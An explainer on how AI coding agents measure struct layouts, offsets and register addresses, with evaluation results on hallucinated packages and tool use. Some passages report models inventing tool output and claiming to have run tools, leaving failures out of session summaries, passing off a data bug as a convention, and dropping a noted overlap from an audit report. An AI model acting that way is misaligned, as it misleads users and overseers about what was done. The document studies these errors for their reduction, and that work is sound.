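#### How many errors were wrong register values?

Zhao and colleagues come closest to counting wrong register values. In another part of the experiment, agents could run their firmware, change the simulated inputs and inspect the hardware. This feedback raised the overall pass rate from 79.9% to 89.1%. The researchers examined 309 cases in which it fixed a task that had failed. The case numbers in the table are calculated from the researchers' percentages.

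| What the feedback revealed or helped to fix | Share | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed thresholds or pin signals | 33.0% | 102 |
| Driver bugs, such as wrong register addresses, bitmasks or scaling formulas | 27.2% | 84 |
| Run-time errors that took several rounds of debugging | 25.6% | 79 |
| Faults visible on displays, lights or other outputs | 14.2% | 44 |

The 84 driver bugs correspond to about 1.8% of the 4,784 attempts with full feedback. The category also covers bitmasks and formulas, so this is not an error rate for register addresses alone. The count leaves out any driver bugs in tasks that still failed, and those that an agent fixed in a task it had already passed without feedback. Driver bugs of all kinds must therefore have been more common than 1.8%, but the rate of wrong addresses could be higher or lower than that.

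Some errors in the other categories may also have been wrong values. For example, an agent might reverse a pin signal because it has a false belief about the wiring, or because it knows the wiring but makes a mistake when writing the condition. The published categories don't distinguish between these causes.

These results also don't show whether the agents guessed. The number of files an agent opened is not a reliable sign, because an agent that looks up one relevant header may be better informed than one that reads twenty irrelevant files. Without access to the simulator, Gemini 3.8 Flash used an average of 23.6 steps per task to explore files, while Grok 4.6 and the GPT models used only three to six. Yet Gemini passed 90.3% of the tasks and Grok passed 89.5%.

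Many of the remaining failures had little to do with a lack of observations. Zhao and colleagues examined 501 attempts that failed even with full feedback. In 96.8% of them, the agent had run the simulator and changed its inputs. Most often, in 43.1% of cases, the agent overlooked a bug already visible in its own output. In another 34.9%, it tested only normal inputs and missed the one that caused the failure.

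Firmware can also fail when every register value is correct. In *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development*, García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on five control tasks, such as filling and draining a tank. The simulated sensors sent readings as messages, which removed most board-specific details. The researchers designed the tasks so that failures would come from the control logic, such as a wrong timeout or a decision based on an old sensor reading. GPT-5.4 had the highest pass rate across the study's 420 runs but still failed some of its runs.

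#### Reading register maps from code

*FlexEmu* (2025) uses a language model to extract registers, their fields and their base addresses from existing driver code, so that software can imitate the device. The model sometimes returned the name of a constant or another item in the code instead of the requested number, so *FlexEmu* analyses the code to find the value. A name is safer than a guessed number because software can look it up.

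The system also checks whether the model's answers contradict each other. If one field occupies bits 0 to 3 of a register and another occupies bits 3 to 5, at least one must be wrong. This check can miss wrong answers that are consistent with each other. For example, the STM32F4 family of microcontrollers has four serial ports of the same type at different addresses. If a model swapped two of these addresses, nothing would overlap, and the driver would send data to the wrong port.

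A device can also behave differently from its datasheet. Zhao and colleagues ran 60 pieces of firmware both in the simulator and on physical boards, and the results agreed in 59 cases. The exception used the HMC5883L, a compass sensor that, according to its datasheet, holds its current readings until the firmware has read all three axes. The firmware, written by GPT-6 Luna, read only two, so the simulated compass froze after its first reading. The physical board had a compatible copy of the sensor that did not have this restriction, so the firmware appeared to work there.

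## How does an agent measure a layout or an offset?

An agent measures an offset by getting it from the compiler, the finished program, a data file or a description of the device. Measuring one field usually takes a single command. It is harder to make sure the command is run on the right build, because the output for the wrong build looks just as normal.

### The procedure

Suppose a C program saves records to a file as the five-field structure (`tag`, `id`, `flag`, `value` and `n`), and a user wants a parser that reads `value`. An agent can proceed as follows.

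1. Name the values the parser needs. Here they are the offset of `value` in bytes and the size of a whole record, since the parser also has to find the next record.
2. Identify the target, which is the build and machine that wrote the file. The agent's own computer may have a different layout, and so may the one that will run the parser.
3. Choose the source closest to that target. The program that wrote the file is better than a fresh build of its source code, and a fresh build with the same compiler and flags is better than a format description.
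4. Run the check and read all of its output, including the total size.
5. Record the result with its origin, such as "`value` at byte 16, from `ptype /o` on logger 2.3, 64-bit x86 Linux".
6. Repeat the check when the compiler, its flags, a library or the target changes. This is easier if the command is in the project next to the number.

The second step is easy to skip because many tools have a default target. For example, according to the Debian manual page for *pahole*, a tool that prints structure layouts, the command `pahole list_head` works without a file name. It then prints the layout from the running Linux kernel, which may not be the kernel the user asked about.

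### The instruments

| Instrument | What to write or run | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| C test program | `offsetof(struct sample, value)` and `sizeof(struct sample)` | The compiler, with the headers and flags of that build |
| Clang's layout dump | `clang -cc1 -fdump-record-layouts sample.c` | The compiler, without running a program |
| pahole | `pahole -C sample logger` | Debug information in the program `logger` |
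| GDB | `ptype /o struct sample` | Debug information in the loaded program |
| Rust | `std::mem::offset_of!(Sample, value)` | The Rust compiler, for the Rust type |
| Python's ctypes | `Sample.value.offset` | A field list in the Python code and the platform of the Python interpreter |
| Hex dump | `xxd -g 1 record.bin` | The bytes of one file |
| Register description | A base address plus a register's offset | The device's vendor |

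Debug information describes a program's types, variables and source lines, and a compiler adds it when run with the `-g` option. According to GNU's manual for GDB, a widely used debugger, type information does not change as the program executes. An agent can therefore inspect firmware on a laptop without running it, as long as its copy of GDB supports the device's processor. If the debug information lacks a type's full declaration, GDB prints `<incomplete type>`. If it has no type information for a variable, GDB prints `<data variable, no debug info>`. The agent then has to find the matching debug file or rebuild the program with `-g` and the original flags.

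Clang's dump covers every structure the compiler lays out, but it is harder to read. In the sample output from *dumping a c objects memory layout with clang* (2012), a four-byte integer starts at byte 8 and the next member at byte 16, but the dump doesn't mark the four unused bytes between them. Santagada (2021), in *dump-record-layouts doesn't output field sizes or alignment spaces*, complained to Clang's developers about this and noted that Microsoft's compiler does show the gaps. But Clang can produce layouts for several targets on one computer. A test in its source code, LLVM's *itanium union bitfield*, selects a target with the `-triple` option. The `-cc1` option bypasses the part of Clang that supplies the usual settings, so an agent that uses it has to pass the project's flags itself.

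In Rust or ctypes, an agent measures a copy of the C structure. If it types the field list from memory and leaves out `flag`, `Sample.value.offset` is 8 on 64-bit x86 Linux. That is the correct offset in the Python class, but `value` is still at offset 16 in the C program. The agent should take the fields from the C header and compare the total size with the size the C compiler gives.

The result of `offset_of!` can also become outdated because Rust's default layout may change between compilations, according to *Macro offset_of* in the official Rust documentation. An agent can use the macro in the program but should not copy its result into a file for later builds.

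### Measuring the five-field structure

An agent that adds up the sizes of the fields before `value` gets 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. To check this number, it can compile a short program that includes the real header:

```c
#include <stddef.h>
#include <stdio.h>
#include "sample.h"

int main(void) {
    printf("value %zu, n %zu, size %zu\n",
           offsetof(struct sample, value),
           offsetof(struct sample, n),
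           sizeof(struct sample));
}
```

On 64-bit x86 Linux with default settings, this program prints `value 16, n 24, size 32`. With GCC's `-m32` option, which selects 32-bit x86, it prints `value 12, n 20, size 24`. Neither result agrees with 6, and because the two differ, the agent needs to know which build wrote the file.

GDB also shows why the sum was wrong. The command `gdb -batch -ex 'ptype /o struct sample' logger` prints the layout and exits. For a 64-bit build, the output in GDB's documented format would be:

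```
/* offset      |    size */  type = struct sample {
/*      0      |       1 */    char tag;
/* XXX  3-byte hole      */
/*      4      |       4 */    int32_t id;
/*      8      |       1 */    char flag;
/* XXX  7-byte hole      */
/*     16      |       8 */    double value;
/*     24      |       2 */    int16_t n;
/* XXX  6-byte padding   */

                               /* total size (bytes):   32 */
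                             }
```

The two holes before `value` take up 3 + 7 = 10 bytes, the difference between 6 and 16. The agent might also have assumed that the next record starts at byte 26, where `n` ends, but the last lines show that it starts at byte 32.

If the target board can't easily run the test program, the agent can compile a source file that includes the header, using the board's compiler with `-g`, and then run pahole on the object file. The source file should declare a variable of type `struct sample`, because compilers often omit unused types from the debug information.

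Agreement between the test program and GDB is some evidence that the answer is right, but both answers come from the same compiler, so both will be wrong in the same way if the agent built for the wrong machine. A record from the real program is a more independent check.

### Reading a known file

The most useful file is one whose contents the agent already knows. Suppose the user runs the logger once with `tag` set to the letter A, `id` to the hexadecimal number 11223344, `flag` to 5a, `value` to 0.1 and `n` to hexadecimal 7788. If the padding happens to be zero, a hex dump of the record from 64-bit x86 Linux looks like this:

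```
00000000: 41 00 00 00 44 33 22 11 5a 00 00 00 00 00 00 00
00000010: 9a 99 99 99 99 99 b9 3f 88 77 00 00 00 00 00 00
```

The eight bytes of 0.1 begin with `9a` at the start of the second line. That line's label, `10`, is hexadecimal for byte 16. The bytes of `id` appear in reverse, as usual on x86. In a record from a 32-bit build, `9a` would appear at byte 12.

If the agent has no known record, the file's length can narrow the choice. A file of 2,424 bytes with no header fits only the 24-byte layout of a 32-bit build, since 2,424 is not a multiple of the 64-bit size, 32, or the packed size, 16. A file of 2,400 bytes fits all three layouts, so the agent would need other evidence.

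pahole can also apply a layout to the bytes of a file. The command `pahole --count 3 -C sample logger --prettify log.bin` prints the first three records with their field names. Debian's manual does this with a table from a kernel module, in which each 64-byte record holds an eight-byte checksum and a name. The output contains readable names such as `module_layout` and `no_llseek`. With the wrong record size, the names after the first would probably start in the middle or run into other data.

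### Register addresses

For device registers, the closest equivalent of debug information is a machine-readable description, which many makers of Arm microcontrollers publish as XML files in the CMSIS-SVD format. Each file lists a `baseAddress` for every peripheral and an `addressOffset` for every register, and the register's address is their sum. The agent should check that the file covers the exact chip, since related chips may put the same peripheral at different addresses.

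Some details depend on the board, such as the register spacing of the 16550 serial controller. Linux boards often record this spacing in a devicetree, a description of the hardware, where a `reg-shift` value of 2 means the registers are 2² = 4 bytes apart. Looking this up is safer than reading addresses on the device until one returns a plausible value, because some reads change the device's state. But these files only describe the hardware, and a compatible copy of a chip can behave differently, as the compass sensor in the firmware tests did.

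### How Linux avoids fixed offsets

Some programs don't need a hard-coded offset. The best-developed example is BPF, a system for loading small programs into a running Linux kernel, for instance to monitor processes. These programs often read kernel structures such as `task_struct`, so a fixed offset that is right on one kernel can be wrong on another. Nakryiko's *BPF CO-RE (Compile Once – Run Everywhere)* gives the example of a field that moves from offset 16 to 24.

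Developers used to solve this by shipping a compiler with the program and compiling on every machine. That gives the right offsets, but the machine needs matching kernel headers, and Nakryiko reports that compiling even a small BPF program could take minutes on a busy server. His alternative, CO-RE, needs only one compilation and has three parts:

- The kernel carries a compact description of its own types, in a format called BTF, and makes it available at `/sys/kernel/btf/vmlinux`. BTF can be up to 100 times smaller than DWARF, the usual debug format on Linux, so it is practical to include in every kernel.
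- When Clang compiles the BPF program, it records which field each instruction reads. This record is a CO-RE relocation.
- When the program starts, a library called libbpf looks up the field's name in the running kernel's BTF and writes the correct offset into the instruction.

*BPF LLVM Relocations*, a page of the kernel documentation, shows what Clang records for a structure with two integers, `a` and `b`. The relocation for `b` contains the structure's type number and the string `0:1`, where 1 is the position of `b` in the list of members, counting from zero. libbpf uses these to get the name `b` and find that member's offset in the target kernel.

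The agent can use `BPF_CORE_READ(task, pid)` to read `pid` without knowing its offset. To see the layout, it can run `bpftool btf dump file /sys/kernel/btf/vmlinux format c`, which prints the kernel's types as a C header.

Nakryiko warns in the *BPF CO-RE reference guide* that libbpf adjusts a field's offset automatically but not its size, so a read can still be too short or too long. If `BPF_CORE_READ` encounters an invalid pointer, it returns 0, which may look like a real value. To detect this error, a program can call the lower-level `bpf_core_read` and check its return value.

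A field can also keep its name and change its meaning. Some time after version 4.6, the kernel switched `utime`, a process's running time, from clock ticks to nanoseconds. On an older kernel with 250 ticks per second, a process that has run for two seconds has a `utime` of 500. A program that expects nanoseconds would report half a microsecond, even though it read the right field at the right offset. CO-RE lets the program check the kernel version and convert, but the programmer has to know about the change.

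In an ordinary C program, if the code includes the real header and reads `record.value`, the compiler fills in the offset at every build. An agent should prefer this to hard-coding an offset such as 16 wherever the data comes from the same build. It doesn't help with a file written by a build with a different layout.

### How a measurement can mislead

The most likely mistake is to measure the agent's own machine. Agents often work in containers, which share the kernel of the computer they run on, so `pahole task_struct` prints that computer's layout. If the user has sent a memory dump from a server, that layout may not match it. Layouts can also differ between platforms. GDB's test of `ptype /o`, available in Debian's *ptype-offsets.exp*, runs only on platforms with 64-bit pointers and 64-bit `long` integers, because the gaps it checks for may not exist elsewhere. Running `file logger` first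 shows whether `logger` is a 32-bit or 64-bit program and which processor it is for.

Debug information can come from a different build of the same program, and its offsets may then be wrong. For the kernel whose `real_parent` field starts at 2176, a debug file from a build without the guard value would give 2168. The linker can place the same build ID in a program and its debug file, which helps an agent avoid a mismatch. pahole uses this ID to find the debug file for the running kernel. For other programs, an agent can run `readelf -n` on both files and compare the IDs.

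A kernel module's type data often refers to numbered entries in the main kernel's BTF. *BPF Type Format (BTF)*, the format's specification, explains that these references become invalid when the main kernel's type data changes. Newer versions of pahole can add a short description of the types involved, which lets the kernel match the references to its own types again when it loads the module.

The values in a sample file may not show where a field begins or how long it is. If `value` is 0 in every record and the padding is also 0, a parser that reads from byte 8 + 1 = 9 gets the same answer as one that reads from 16. A `value` of 21.5 is only slightly better, because its first five bytes are zeros and look like padding. That is why 0.1 was a good choice for the test record. Small integers can also hide a field's size, because a length of 80 followed by zeros could be a field of two, four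 or eight bytes.

#### Units and number bases

BTF gives a structure's size in bytes but its members' offsets in bits. In a BTF listing of the five-field structure, the size is 32 and `id` has a `bits_offset` of 32, so the correct byte offset of `id` is 32 / 8 = 4. An agent that mistook the bits for bytes would read the start of the next record.

Confusing number bases causes smaller errors that are harder to notice. With the `--hex` option, pahole prints the offset of `n` as `0x18`, which is 24 in decimal. If the agent drops the `0x` when copying the offset into code, the parser reads from byte 18, in the middle of `value`. Dump tools can cause the same confusion, since the position that `xxd` labels `00000010` in hexadecimal is `0000020` in `od`, which uses octal by default. In GDB, the agent can choose decimal with `/d` or hexadecimal with `/x`.

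#### Errors in tools and documentation

The tool itself can be wrong, though this is rare. In a review of the code for `ptype /o` on a GDB mailing list, hosted by Sourceware (2017), a reviewer noticed that a draft put an eight-byte field at offset 24 and the next field at 48 without reporting a gap. The reviewer had GDB calculate the eight-byte field's address in a structure that starts at address 0, which gives the offset directly, and got 16. The draft's output also placed a field at offset 88 in a 72-byte structure, so comparing the offsets with the total size could also have revealed the error. For the five-field structure, the command for the address check is `p /d &((struct sample *) 0)->value`.

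Official documentation can contain similar errors. *BPF LLVM Relocations* gives a size of 8 bytes for a structure whose third member starts at byte 8 (bit 64), so the structure must be larger. An instruction further down the page gives the size as 12 bytes. Checking that every field fits inside the structure takes a few seconds and catches such errors without a second tool.

### What to report without a measurement

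An agent with no compiler for the target, no debug information and no sample file can still continue with a labelled assumption, but the label should name the condition that makes the value correct. "16 if the logger is a 64-bit x86 Linux build" is better than "probably 16" because it gives the user something to check, and they may be able to confirm it immediately.

| Basis for the value | What the agent can report |
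|---|---|
| It compiled the structure on its own computer | "`value` is at byte 16 on my 64-bit machine. I have not checked your board." |
| It read a format description | "The description of version 2.1 puts `value` at byte 16. I don't know which version wrote this file." |
| It applied the ABI's rules to the declaration | "`value` should be at byte 16 in a 64-bit x86 Linux build without packing." |
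| It remembered the number | "I have assumed byte 16 from memory and have not checked it." |

The agent should also say which check would settle the question. For the parser, it could write, "Please run `pahole -C sample logger` on the machine that writes the file and send me the output. If `value` is not at byte 16, the parser needs a different offset." If the logger has no debug information, the agent could ask for one record with known values instead.

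The same information belongs in the code, where the next developer will see it:

```c
/* ASSUMED, not measured: 64-bit x86 Linux, no packing.
   Check with: pahole -C sample logger */
#define VALUE_OFFSET 16
```

If two builds are equally likely, the agent can name both offsets and make the choice a setting, so that the user can correct it without editing the parser. A parser with a wrong offset usually leaves the original file intact, and the user can run it again after correcting the number. If the code writes to a device or changes a file in place, a wrong offset may destroy data or put the hardware into an unsafe state, so the agent should leave the write disabled until someone has measured the offset.

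## How far does access to tools reduce the errors?

An agent can determine an offset with one command, but only if it has a suitable tool and uses it. It must also copy the result correctly into its code or report. The agent in the log-file example had a compiler but never ran it.

A short formula shows how these steps combine. Let p be the chance that a guess is wrong, a the chance that a suitable tool is available, u the chance that the agent uses an available tool, and e the chance that the final value is wrong even though the agent measured it. The chance of a wrong value is then

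(1 − a × u) × p + a × u × e.

Suppose a tool is always available, and the agent measures 70% of the values and guesses the rest. If 20% of the guesses and 2% of the measured values are wrong, then 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 2% = 7.4% of all values are wrong. Measuring 95% of the values would reduce this to 2.9%, while eliminating the errors in measured values but still measuring only 70% would reduce it only to 6%.

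The formula assumes that the values an agent doesn't measure are no easier to guess than the rest. The agent will make fewer errors than the formula predicts if it skips measuring only the values it knows, and more if it skips those it is wrongly sure about. Researchers have mostly studied the quantities in the formula separately, and often outside low-level work.

### The same model with and without a tool

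Two studies of low-level work compared the same models with and without a tool. In the firmware tests by Zhao and colleagues, access to a simulator cut the failure rate by almost half, from 20.1% to 10.9%. LOHRE, the system that reconstructs structures from compiled programs, got 90.8% of the Windows structures wrong when it could not run the code and 64.4% when it could, a relative reduction of 29%. Many errors remained in both studies, because agents can overlook bugs in their own output and a program may never use a given field.

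Models sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist, and there is more research on this error. Packages are ready-made software that developers install by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A package name, like an offset, has to be exact, and a single request can check it. Unlike a wrong offset, an invented name usually causes an error as soon as someone tries to install it. The exception is slopsquatting, in which an attacker has registered the invented name and put malicious code behind it.

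Spracklen and colleagues set the baseline by generating 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024, as Churilov recounts in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026). On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models.

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reports that retrieval substantially reduced the number of invented package names and largely preserved the quality of the code. In retrieval, software looks up relevant packages and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. *PackMonitor* (2026) reports that further training on examples with valid names brought the rate of invented names as low as 2.66% for certain models.

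#### Retrieval in small models

Djire and colleagues found that retrieval helped less consistently in eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They took the 1,000 most popular packages in each of four programming languages, had another model turn each package's description into a coding request, and asked the eight models to recommend packages for these requests. Retrieval lowered the share of invented package names in 18 of the 32 combinations of model and language.

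If retrieval had no effect and each combination were equally likely to improve or get worse, 18 or more would improve about 30% of the time. This estimate is rough, because the combinations are not independent and the count ignores the size of each change. Still, in 14 combinations, having the relevant facts in the prompt did not lead to fewer invented names. The instructions may have contributed, since they told the models to reply only with a list of packages, which left no room to express doubt.

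Retrieval did better when the request contained an invented name. Such requests raised the share of invented names by up to 45 percentage points, and for Ruby the share reached 80.9% to 95.2%. In this test, retrieval and having the model review its own answer both outperformed every method that only changed how the model chose its next word. A wrong offset in a code comment can mislead an agent in a similar way, so a lookup may help most when the agent has already read a number that looks authoritative.

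#### Newer models

Churilov reran the original Python and JavaScript prompts in April 2026 on five newer models, collecting one answer per prompt. Invented names made up 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages the models mentioned. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8%, so the large gap between open and commercial models had disappeared. But the best commercial models had not become more reliable at recalling package names on these prompts. The lowest rate was 3.63%, for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo in the original study.

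GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented names among the packages it mentioned (5.02%) but the lowest share of answers with an invented name (2.15%), mainly because it declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. A model can therefore lower its error rate per answer by not answering, which may or may not be what the user wants.

There is less evidence on agents that can search for packages. TrendAI's *Slopsquatting When AI Agents Hallucinate Malicious Packages* compared plain models with coding agents on 100 tasks. The plain models invented no package names in most tasks, but occasionally invented two to four when a prompt asked for several new libraries. Agents with step-by-step reasoning and live web search invented names at roughly half the rate, but still invented one or two on some of the same prompts. TrendAI, a security vendor, did not compare identical models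 with and without search, so the effect of search alone is unclear.

#### A lookup can give the wrong answer

The researchers' own lookups also produced errors. Churilov's earlier versions checked names against package lists from 2025, which lacked newer packages. They also confused the names that programs import with the names that developers install. For example, Python programs import `yaml` from a package called PyYAML. When Churilov corrected these problems and checked the live registries, every model's error rate fell by about a fifth.

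Djire and colleagues point out that earlier studies also mistook modules that come with a programming language, such as Python's `math`, for invented ones because they are not in any registry. This inflated the rates for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points. An old package list, or debug information from an old build, can mislead an agent in the same way.

A registry lookup is also limited, because it can confirm that a package exists but not that it is the one the agent needs. At least 23 of the names that models suggested to Churilov had once hosted malware, which the registries later removed. An agent that checked one of those names before the removal would have found that the package existed. Similarly, `offsetof` can't show whether the user's file matches the agent's header.

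### Requests for a tool that is missing

When an agent lacks the tool it needs, its honesty may depend on how the user phrases the request. Anthropic tested this in two ways on Claude Mythos 5. In one test, the user asked for the exact command to operate a program that was not in the model's training data. The model could not look up the command, and it said so in every case.

In the other test, the user asked the model to run code, read a file or query a database, but the model had no tool to do so. Mythos 5 was honest about 87% of the time. In the remaining cases, it invented the output and led the user to believe that it had run a tool. Claude Opus 4.8 was honest 95% of the time. Anthropic built this test from requests on which an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had failed, so the 13% failure rate is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 invents output on ordinary requests.

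The wording could matter for offsets too. If a user asks a model without a compiler for the offset of `value`, it may reply that it doesn't know the target. If the user writes "compile this and tell me the offset", the same model may be more likely to give a number and describe a run that never happened. This is an extrapolation, because neither test involved memory layouts.

An agent can also lack the file it needs to measure. Anthropic tested models on prompts that referred to something absent, such as a forgotten attachment. Mythos 5 was honest about the absence 82% of the time, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 94% for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. If a user asks about the layout in `sample.h` but forgets to attach it, the agent should request the file, because the `sample.h` it remembers may have different fields.

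A model can invent fewer tool results and still make more confident guesses. According to thezvi's *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on OpenAI's system card for that model, OpenAI's tests on typical user traffic showed a large drop in fabricated tool results but a rise in overconfident answers. A developer who tracks only fabricated results could therefore miss an increase in unverified assertions.

### Does the agent use an available tool?

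Anthropic tests for what it calls lazy investigation with small programs that contain misleading code. In one example, a function silently caps one of its arguments. The model has to say what value results when a second function calls the first, and it can answer correctly only if it traces the call through several files. Finding the `#pragma pack` line that changes a structure in another header takes the same kind of tracing.

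In another of the company's tests, the user passes on a colleague's example of an unfamiliar command. The example contains a subtle mistake, and the model has the tools to check it. The table shows the results of both tests and of the test of the unfamiliar command without tools.

| Model | Tracing code across files | Unfamiliar command, no tools | Colleague's wrong example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 25% wrong | Worse than Opus 4.8 | Worse than Opus 4.8 |
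| Claude Opus 4.8 | All correct | Near perfect | Near perfect |
| Claude Mythos 5 | One question wrong | Perfect | Worse than Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | A different task | Not reported | Near perfect, in the later version of the test |

Opus 4.8 tended to read the documentation first and then run the right command. Mythos 5 was more likely to run the colleague's command as given and correct itself afterwards. This can be reasonable if a wrong command is harmless and causes an error, but it works badly for offsets because a wrong offset often causes no error. It can also do damage if the command changes something. Anthropic emphasises this danger in the Opus 5 version of the test, which rewards a model for reading the documentation before running a command that could alter a system.

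Anthropic also replaced the code-tracing questions for Opus 5. In the new test, a computing job has failed, the evidence about the cause is confusing, and a careless investigator might take a healthy machine out of service. Opus 5 reached the right conclusion every time, but the right conclusion was always to do nothing, so a model that never acted would get a perfect score without investigating. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 4.7 scored higher than Mythos 5 because it was more hesitant to act, not because it was more thorough.

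A model that scores well on these tests may still guess in daily work. Mythos 5 missed only one code-tracing question, yet it stated guesses as facts in 41 of the 886 uses that Anthropic examined. Anthropic says its tests are simple and short, and less predictive of the long sessions in which Claude is most likely to cut corners. A test question about the value of one argument also makes it fairly obvious that the model needs to investigate, whereas an offset is usually one detail of a larger task, and the user may never mention it.

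The next system card, for Claude Mythos 5.1, includes neither test. In it, Anthropic says the model is less likely than its predecessors to hallucinate inputs, but also lists easy-to-check guesses among its weaknesses.

#### Too much reasoning and too many calls

Longer reasoning can lead an agent to use its tools less. In *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (2026), Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, who built a harness and tested it with 38 models, argue that a model that reasons for too long starts to assume things about its environment and may skip checks. The log-file agent fits this description. Too little reasoning, they add, causes other problems, such as repeated calls and a shallow search.

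Using tools more often is not always better. In the firmware tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash took far more steps to explore files than Grok 4.6 but passed about as many tasks. Tool calls also take time. When Gupta and colleagues removed the time and memory limits from Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, success rates rose by roughly 5 to 10%. Some of that gain may come from the extra memory rather than extra checks, but an agent with a strict time limit has to choose what to measure.

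### Telling the model to look first

Developers can instruct an agent to check more, but Gupta and colleagues found no single wording that worked for every family of models. Claude models responded to a numeric target, such as "make 50+ tool calls". Given the same prompt, Gemini and Grok frequently made empty calls until they reached the number. A general request to use tools as much as possible worked better for those two.

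The empty calls show that a quota is weak, because an agent can make fifty calls without using the compiler to check the field it needs. In the formula, u is the chance that the agent measures the value in question, and more calls may leave it unchanged.

It is also unclear how much these instructions improved the results. With its complete harness, the team matched or exceeded the developers' published scores in 61 of 66 comparisons. But the harness also had better error messages and safer editing, so the result can't be attributed to the instructions alone. The team also found that one benchmark, SWE-Bench-Pro, let agents see later versions of the code, which inflated some scores by up to 6.9%. A test of instructions that encourage exploration has to block this kind of access, or it may reward agents for finding the published solution.

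For memory layouts, an instruction can name the values that need a measurement instead of a number of calls. For example:

```
Before you write an offset, a structure size or a register address
into code, print it from the target's compiler, debug information
or register description. Put the command in a comment.
If you cannot measure the value, label it as an assumption.
Convert between number bases with a command.
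```

The last line guards against misread hexadecimal offsets such as `0x18`, which `printf '%d\n' 0x18` converts to 24. Requiring the agent to include the command lets the user see which values it claims to have measured and repeat the check.

No experiment described here has tested this wording. It should help most if agents skip checks because they don't know the user wants them. It would help less against confabulation, although the instruction also covers offsets the agent doesn't doubt. Anthropic did not expect better prompts to solve its models' verification problems in general. An agent can ignore even a precise instruction unless the harness enforces it.

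### Does the correct result reach the user?

After a successful measurement, an agent still has to copy the result. In *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, Hoang measured how often this step goes wrong in an agent for travellers. The agent only had to present a list of flights that the search tools had already returned. The 200 trials covered 50 queries, with four ways of presenting each result.

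In the three formats that the model wrote itself, 11 to 13% of the table cells did not match the source. The model got times wrong, shortened names and left out rows, with no error message. In the fourth format, the software sent the tool's data alongside the model's text, so the model did not have to copy it and every value was correct by design. The delay was also 3.8 times shorter than for a table in Markdown, a simple text format.

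Such an error rate could cancel the benefit of measuring. If an agent guessed wrong 5% of the time but miscopied correct results 12% of the time, guessing would be more accurate. GDB prints an offset and a size for each of the structure's five fields. If each of these ten numbers had an independent 12% chance of being miscopied, the agent would get all ten right only 28% of the time.

For a short layout, these figures are probably much too pessimistic. Hoang counted shortened names as errors, which may be harmless in a list of flights. The formats also differed most on the largest results, where one silently dropped data, another stopped partway through, and the third handled them but took 1.5 times as long. A printout of `task_struct`, which has about 200 fields, is closer to these large results than a printout of five fields is. But the study covers only one travel service, so its percentages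 may not hold for compiler output.

#### Results that lose something on the way

The harness can alter a result before the model reads it. Gupta and colleagues' harness cuts the middle out of long outputs and keeps the beginning and end, so that final test results survive. That suits a test run, but the offset of a field halfway through `task_struct` could fall into the gap. Gemini's trouble in the astropy session began with a gap of this kind. An agent can avoid the problem by requesting only the relevant line:

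```
pahole -C task_struct vmlinux | grep real_parent
```

The agent still has to read the line carefully. A search for `parent` would return both `parent` and `real_parent`.

Labels in a tool's output can also cause confusion. Gupta and colleagues found that line numbers help most models when they view a file, but that Grok 4.20 did better without them. A hex dump likewise begins each row with an offset, and a model might mistake part of it for data.

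An agent that measures a value correctly can still introduce an error when it edits the code. Suppose it has measured 16 and needs to replace a 12 in the parser. If the harness silently replaces every 12 in the file, it may also change a buffer size or a date format. Gupta and colleagues' harness rejects an edit that matches more than one place and prompts the model to be more specific. After a successful edit, it returns the changed lines so the model can check them.

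#### Results that the agent plays down

An agent can read a result correctly and still leave it out of its report. Anthropic tested this by asking models to summarize records of coding sessions that had gone partly wrong, for example because tests had failed. Claude Mythos Preview left out the important failures 27.6% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 3.7% of the time. Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 but much better than the other models. Anthropic deliberately chose sessions in which the original model had misled the user, so the rates do not apply to ordinary summaries.

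Sometimes a model mentions a problem but makes it sound intentional. In another of Anthropic's tests, a script calculated statistics for 42 people and counted the two with no recorded age as zero years old. Opus 4.8 corrected the calculation and explained the change. Mythos 5 told the user about the zeros and their effect, but called them a convention and kept them. Both replies disclosed the zeros, but Mythos 5's user had to recognise that they were a problem.

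During an expense audit, an early version of Opus 5 found that two overlapping rules would count the same receipt twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would include both charges and note the overlap, but its final report gave the inflated total without the note. An agent could fail similarly with a memory layout if it saw different offsets from two builds, picked one, and didn't mention the other.

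#### Letting software copy the number

Hoang's fourth format suggests a remedy for copying errors, which is to keep the model from retyping the value. A C program can already let the compiler fill in the offset, but a parser in Python needs a number from somewhere. The agent can have the test program write it:

```c
#include <stddef.h>
#include <stdio.h>
#include "sample.h"

int main(void) {
    printf("VALUE_OFFSET = %zu\n", offsetof(struct sample, value));
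    printf("RECORD_SIZE = %zu\n", sizeof(struct sample));
}
```

If the agent saves this output as `layout.py`, the Python parser can import both numbers. On 64-bit x86 Linux, the file would contain 16 and 32, and if the structure changes, the agent only has to run the program again. The parser would read from the right byte even if the agent misquoted the offset in its message to the user, as long as the agent compiled the program for the machine that wrote the data.

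## What changes when checks are enforced?

An enforced check runs whether or not the agent chooses to run it, and it can block the work. In the earlier example, an agent that measured 70% of its values got 7.4% of all values wrong. If a check forced it to measure every value, the error rate would fall to 2%. Some of the remaining errors would be values from the wrong build, which a check that used the same build would miss.

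Enforced checks range from one line of C to a formal proof. The more elaborate ones can catch faulty logic as well as wrong numbers, but for a single offset the one-line check is often the most useful.

### A static assertion on the offset

A static assertion is a condition that the compiler evaluates while it builds a program. If the condition is false, the build stops. Suppose an agent has added up the field sizes of the five-field structure (`tag`, `id`, `flag`, `value` and `n`) and written the results into its parser as constants. Two assertions compare them with the real header:

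```c
#include <stddef.h>
#include "sample.h"

#define VALUE_OFFSET 6
#define RECORD_SIZE  16

_Static_assert(offsetof(struct sample, value) == VALUE_OFFSET,
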